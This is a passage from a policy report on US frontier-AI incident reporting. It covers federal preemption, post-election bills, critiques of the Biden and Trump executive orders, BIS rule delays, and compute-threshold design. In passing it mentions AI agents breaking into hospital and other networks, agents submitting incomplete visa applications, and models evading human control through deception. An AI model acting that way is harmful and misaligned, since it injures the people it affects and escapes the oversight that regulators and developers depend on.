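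On 19 November Trahan announced a different approach, "floor preemption", in which the federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. If Congress set the deadline for reporting incidents at 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline.

Other comparisons would be harder. Suppose a state demanded a report within 24 hours, but only if someone had died, while the federal act covered every serious intrusion and allowed 15 days. The state's deadline would be stricter but its scope narrower, so somebody would have to decide whether the state law as a whole was "more protective". Butler proposes writing strong federal rules and letting courts settle direct conflicts in the ordinary way. This example involves no direct conflict, because a developer can obey both laws.

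Fiefia wants Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, but he opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Incident reporting doesn't fit neatly into either category, since an AI agent that breaks into a Utah hospital's systems may be running on computers in Virginia.

#### Other bills

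Several bills would go beyond reporting. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run an evaluation program for advanced AI. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which combines a framework for testing frontier models before deployment with voluntary incident reports. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to ensure that the most powerful systems can be shut down. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an independent regulator, with industry input, to vet models.

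### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may now advance a reworked FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Besides the floor for state laws, the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She has released a summary but not the full text.

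The timetable changed as well. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Bills expire if Congress has not passed them by the end of its term in early January, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers. The annual defense bill offered one last chance to act before the term ended. The Legal 500 listed AI among that bill's open issues before the election, but an attempt to attach preemption to the previous year's bill had failed.

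The new majority can decide which bills get hearings and votes in the House. Passing one in the Senate against united Republican opposition would normally take 60 votes, four more than Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which is at least 31 more House members and 11 more senators than Democrats have, if everyone voted. Trump has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" standard that displaces conflicting state laws, while a federal floor would leave stricter state laws in force. Trahan's bill therefore probably needs either his consent or support from many Republicans.

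Republican votes are possible. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, so senators from both parties have already opposed broad preemption. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate the causes of AI malfunctions. They may find it easiest to agree on incident reporting, because OpenAI has said it would support a mandatory system.

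The Democrats also have to decide who is in charge of AI policy in the House. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take subjects away from their committees.

States may act first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which could make those states less willing to help the administration attack other states' AI laws.

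## Are these frameworks too complex and too slow?

Critics of Biden's order often called it too complicated for a technology that changes so quickly. This complaint combines three claims that need different evidence. A president may put too much into one order, agencies may take too long to carry it out, and the definitions they write, such as a threshold for the number of training operations, may be out of date before anyone enforces them.

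### The critics' case

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified in March 2024 at a House hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". He described Order 14110 as a "wide-ranging 100-plus page directive". He wanted standards to evolve through continuing talks between companies, officials and others, so that they match the technology more closely. He also wanted Congress to divide AI policy into small pieces and to judge AI systems by their results rather than their inputs. By that test, a training-compute threshold is the wrong measure because compute is an input.

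Other critics made similar points. Stout (2023), in *Biden’s AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner*, called the order "sweeping" and thought it could do "quite a bit of mischief". Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, the Mercatus Center's brief on the Defense Production Act, found the order "expansive and interventionist" compared with the two AI orders of Trump's first term.

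*Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023) gave the most detailed warning about carrying out the order. It predicted that the White House would struggle to coordinate so much policy, and that agencies would claim authority over the same conduct. The government also lacked experts to check whether companies complied, since new PhDs could earn $800,000 a year in industry. The paper also predicted that newer companies that had no part in the drafting would find it harder to enter the market.

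Together, these objections make a serious case. An agency with too few experts receives a long list of tasks, spends months agreeing on definitions with other agencies, and issues a rule designed for models from two years earlier. Large developers can afford to comply, but small ones may not be able to, and nobody reports the dangers that officials failed to foresee.

Trump's stated reasons for replacing the order were somewhat different. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control" and "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation. It did not identify a particular requirement or complain about delay or outdated definitions. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text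 of Order 14179, also called for AI systems free from "engineered social agendas".

By then, frontier developers had answered one survey under the reporting section, so their experience offers little support for the claim that reporting was burdensome.

### A long order with a short reporting section

Biden's order was certainly long. It fills 36 pages in the Federal Register (2023), so Thierer's figure of more than 100 pages must refer to a version with less text on each page.

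| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 20,000 words | About 1,100 words |
| Tasks, by the Congressional Research Service's counts | More than 100 | 9 |
| Latest fixed deadline | 600 days after signing | 60 days after signing |

The count of more than 100 comes from the research service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Stanford's count of 150 requirements is probably higher because it divides the work more finely, so using it would exaggerate the contrast with Trump's nine.

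The duty to report on models and computing clusters, including the interim thresholds, takes up about 500 of the order's 20,000 words, and most of the order covers other subjects. According to Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), 21 of the 150 requirements concerned hiring AI specialists for the government, almost as many as the 23 on safety testing, critical infrastructure and weapons combined.

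Some readers thought the order did too little. A lawyer at Foley & Lardner compared it to setting up a study group to form a committee. *On the Executive Order*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that Biden had mostly demanded reports, "almost entirely from within the government".

But those internal reports could have led to rules for companies. Homeland Security's study of AI and weapons had to include recommendations for regulating how developers train, release and use models. Other officials had to build NIST's voluntary risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, then take steps to make at least parts of those guidelines compulsory. A company planning its investments could reasonably worry that binding rules would follow.

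#### Did the other tasks get in the way?

Some parts of the order were slow by design, because one task had to wait for another. Biden gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways of labelling AI-generated content. It then had 180 days to write guidance, and the budget office had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. If every office had used all its time, the last guidance would have been due on 21 June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

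Biden avoided this problem in the reporting section by setting interim thresholds. Until NIST's guidance on red-teaming was ready, developers also had to report any test results on a short list of dangers.

The coordination problems that the GW Regulatory Studies Center feared did not stop the early work. After 90 days, Stanford HAI found that the government was moving quickly and was more open than it had been under earlier AI orders.

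The breadth of the order probably did more political damage. Thierer objected to its language on algorithmic discrimination, and Mehra to its mixing of defense powers with concerns about bias and lost jobs. Trump revoked the whole order in one line. If Biden had put the reporting duty in a separate order, complaints about social agendas would have given Trump no reason to revoke it. The duty might still not have survived, because critics also objected to its legal basis. In February 2024, 20 state attorneys general complained to the Commerce Department that the order was about regulating technology, not producing anything.

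A shorter order also has to leave out tasks that someone may want later. In 2023 Biden gave the Pentagon and Homeland Security 180 days to test AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in government software. In 2026 Trump created a clearinghouse for much the same problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the two orders are similar.

### Where 448 days went

BIS sent out its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, two days before his deadline. It published the proposed rule on day 317 and still had no final rule when Trump revoked the order on day 448.

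Public consultation accounts for little of this time, as the comment period lasted only 30 days. BIS took 229 days to get from the survey to the proposal. During that period it drafted the rule, and the White House budget office reviewed it, as it does for all rules classed as significant. Another 101 days passed between the end of the comment period and the revocation.

The rule for cloud companies is better evidence for the critics. Trump ordered identity checks on foreign customers in January 2021, and the Commerce Department took three years to propose them. Even though the department then had 357 days before Biden left office, it did not finish that rule either.

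The survey shows that the government can make a compulsory request much faster when it doesn't need a new rule. BIS could probably have surveyed developers again every few months while it worked on the permanent system. That would have kept its information current, but only about companies it already knew of. The proposed rule would have required developers unknown to BIS to come forward too.

### AI progress in the same period

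METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

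If the doubling time is *d* days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. The table applies this formula to the time that had passed since Biden signed his order.

| Stage | Days | Growth at 196 days per doubling | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS sends the survey | 88 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| BIS publishes the proposed rule | 317 | 3.1 times | 5.4 times | 12 times |
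| Trump revokes the order | 448 | 4.9 times | 11 times | 33 times |

The 131-day column suits this period best, because the 89-day estimate relies heavily on models released after the revocation. At the 131-day rate, leading models would have been able to handle tasks about 11 times as long when Trump revoked the order as when it was signed. The figures in the table are projections from a trend, not measurements of the best model on each date. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 estimate of a doubling every 4.2 months is close to the 131-day rate, although it uses a stricter standard of 80% success.

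The comparison shows how much AI models could change while officials were drafting. Officials who planned for a model that could write a short program might have had to deal with one that could do most of a day's programming. Any delay in collecting reports would have left them knowing less about increasingly capable systems.

But a longer time horizon doesn't make a reporting rule obsolete, because officials need to know who holds a model's weights whether the model can work alone for ten minutes or ten hours. METR's tasks also come mostly from software work, so an elevenfold increase in the length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't mean that it is 11 times as dangerous or that it has learned anything about pathogens.

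An election ended the reporting plan, and would have done so even if AI had made no progress, so the comparison doesn't explain why the rule failed either. xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 operations, a month after the revocation, so BIS still had time to cover it as a finished model. BIS was probably too late to get advance notice of it through the quarterly system, because xAI must have planned the training in 2024.

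### Which definitions went out of date

The third claim has the most support, at least for the numerical thresholds. With better training methods and the shift to post-training, the threshold of 10^26 operations no longer separates the most capable models from the rest as well as it was meant to. The requirement of tens of billions of parameters has a similar weakness, because smaller models can become dangerous as methods improve.

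Biden's descriptions in words have lasted better. The interim list of red-teaming subjects included "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". That is broad enough to cover the Anthropic agents that submitted incomplete visa applications in 2026, which few people in 2023 would have predicted. The definition of a dual-use foundation model also mentioned evading human control through deception, which officials still worry about.

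Developers can't be sure what these broad phrases include, which leaves room for argument. But the phrases stay useful, while a numerical threshold, though clear, slowly becomes less useful.

In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register in September 2024, BIS promised to update the thresholds as Biden had instructed, but it wrote the 10^26 figure into the regulation itself. To change that figure, officials would normally have had to propose and finalize an amendment. The cloud proposal was more flexible because it left the technical conditions to a separate notice.

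### What the short order left unsaid

Trump's June 2026 order avoids many of the problems that critics saw in Biden's. It has one main subject, and all its fixed deadlines fell within 60 days. The voluntary testing framework met its 1 August deadline, as Constantin reported.

The agencies moved quickly partly because they were designing a voluntary process, so they did not have to publish a proposal, answer comments or prepare to defend a rule in court. BIS's compulsory survey, which reached developers in 88 days, is a fairer comparison than its unfinished rule.

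The order is also short because Trump left the difficult details to others. The Congressional Research Service points out that he did not define a covered frontier model or say clearly which organisations should do the technical benchmarking. Somebody still had to decide which tasks to test, what result brings a model under the framework and how to protect a developer's secrets. Officials put those decisions in a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework, so outsiders can't see how much complexity remains.

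The burdens of the two systems are hard to compare. BIS published the topics it would ask about, and anyone could object that there were too many. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies participating under Order 14409 may face "more probing questions" about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Answering them could take as much work as answering BIS's questionnaire, although a company can decline.

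Secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the threshold is out of date. In the Federal Register text, Trump tells the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, which suggests that they should keep it current, but he set no date for a review. The NSA's director could adjust the threshold quickly as models improve, without the delay of a public rule, but could also leave it unchanged for years.

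### Remedies and their costs

An agency can keep a threshold current if the number is set outside the main regulation. The regulation could require reports from any developer above the level in the latest official notice, and Commerce could issue a new notice every year. Developers would be less certain about their future duties. A company that had planned a training run just below the threshold might have to report it after all, so Commerce should give warning before a change takes effect. It would also need staff who could judge whether to raise or lower the threshold.

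#### Principles in place of detailed rules

Officials can also write requirements that need fewer updates. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of regulating frontier AI. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, whereas a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Companies can see what a rule requires, and officials can enforce it cheaply, but it may soon be outdated and encourage box-ticking. A principle adapts more easily to new circumstances, but it gives companies less certainty and costs more to enforce, because somebody has to judge whether each company's approach is good enough.

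Schuett and colleagues treat principles and detailed rules as the ends of a spectrum and would choose different points on it for different requirements. For now, they recommend relying mainly on principles, with regulators and third parties closely watching how developers apply them. They say governments should urgently build their own expertise and probably move toward more detailed rules over time.

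The recommendation depends on several assumptions. Schuett and colleagues believe that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. They also assume that developers need supervision because their incentives differ from the public interest. They think regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

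The assumption that regulators can judge company practices is the weakest one for the United States at the end of 2026, because CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director. Without close supervision, each developer would decide for itself whether it had done enough to satisfy a principle, much as it does under the White House accord. Principles are also hard to enforce through the Defense Production Act's criminal penalty, because prosecutors would have to show that a company had willfully withheld required information. That is difficult if the company only had a duty to report "important risks".

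A reporting requirement can use rules for some parts and principles for others. Suppose an agent at Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, breaks into a hospital's network. A rule should set when and to whom Larkfield must report, because the company can follow a 72-hour deadline without debating its purpose. A principle is better for the report's contents, since nobody can list in advance which records will matter. It could require Larkfield to include whatever officials need to understand why the agent acted as it did. BIS's proposal similarly combined fixed dates for notices with an open category for other safety information.

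#### Reports triggered by events

Reporting keeps pace with development if reports are due when a developer plans a release or discovers a breach, rather than on fixed dates. A company that releases six models a year reports more often than one that releases a single model, and officials don't have to revise the schedule.

Event-based reporting depends on the developer recognising the event. OpenAI and Anthropic both found some of their agents' intrusions only by searching old records, and a developer can argue that an event was too minor to count. Frequent releases could also produce more reports than a small office can read. A short quarterly confirmation would still be a useful check alongside event reports.

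#### Expiry dates

A requirement that expires after two or three years forces officials or Congress to decide whether it still makes sense. Otherwise, agencies may keep collecting information that nobody uses.

With an expiry date, a useful duty can lapse because an unrelated quarrel or a late vote delays its renewal, as happened with the Defense Production Act and the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Under Biden's interim thresholds, by contrast, if the Commerce Department missed an update, it would keep receiving reports under the old number. For a duty that costs companies little, an old threshold is usually better than none, so a review date is safer than an expiry date.

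#### Standing authority from Congress

Thierer told Congress that another president could change Biden's order "with the stroke of a pen", and he wanted legislators to create something more stable. Many supporters of reporting requirements also want a statute. Congress could make the reporting duty permanent and let an agency update the technical details.

But Congress is slower than the agencies. More than two and a half years after Thierer testified, it had not passed a national framework for AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center had suggested that Biden's order might relieve some of the pressure on Congress to act.

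The wording of a statute would also matter more now that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in June 2024, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center had warned in 2023 that it might. Congress should therefore state plainly that the agency may change the threshold, and on what grounds. Otherwise, a developer could challenge each update as going beyond the law. Congress would also need to limit how far the agency could raise the threshold, because an administration that opposed reporting could raise it until no company had to report.

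### A threshold that keeps the number of companies constant

BIS said in its proposal that future updates might limit how many more companies had to report. Officials could go further and raise the compute threshold every year so that it always covered five companies. Officials would then know how many reports to expect, and small developers would be unlikely to have to report.

In this invented example, every developer's largest training run grows fourfold each year. Larkfield, the seventh-largest developer, always uses half the compute threshold. In year 1, a model needs 10^26 operations to learn to break into well-defended networks, and better methods halve that amount every year.

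| Number of operations | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that covers five companies | 1 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Larkfield's largest training run | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Compute needed for the dangerous capability | 1 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

In year 1, the threshold works well. Larkfield doesn't have to report, and it doesn't have enough compute to build the dangerous model. In year 2, its largest run uses four times the compute needed for such a model but still falls below the threshold. By year 3, it uses 32 times the compute needed, and officials still receive no report.

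The threshold rises fourfold each year while the compute needed for the dangerous capability halves, so the ratio between them grows eightfold each year. By year 3, the threshold is 64 times the compute needed. Any developer using an amount between the two can build a model with that capability without reporting it. The number of reports has stayed the same only because officials have ignored more and more companies that could cause the same harm.

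To set a threshold that covers exactly five companies, officials also have to know how much compute the sixth company uses, but that company doesn't have to report it. And if two of the five merged, officials would have to lower the threshold to bring in another company, even though its models had not become more dangerous.

A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would cover Larkfield from year 2, but it would miss a developer that used 6 × 10^25 that year. Officials would therefore have to consider lowering the threshold as methods improved. A lower threshold would cover many more companies, including some with harmless models.

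BIS's two-stage design could help officials handle the extra work. Every developer above a low, fixed threshold could send a short email about its plans, and officials could then choose which developers to question in detail. They might always question the five largest and add others whose test results or methods look worrying. The number of emails would grow every year, but a small office could still limit how many long questionnaires it has to read.
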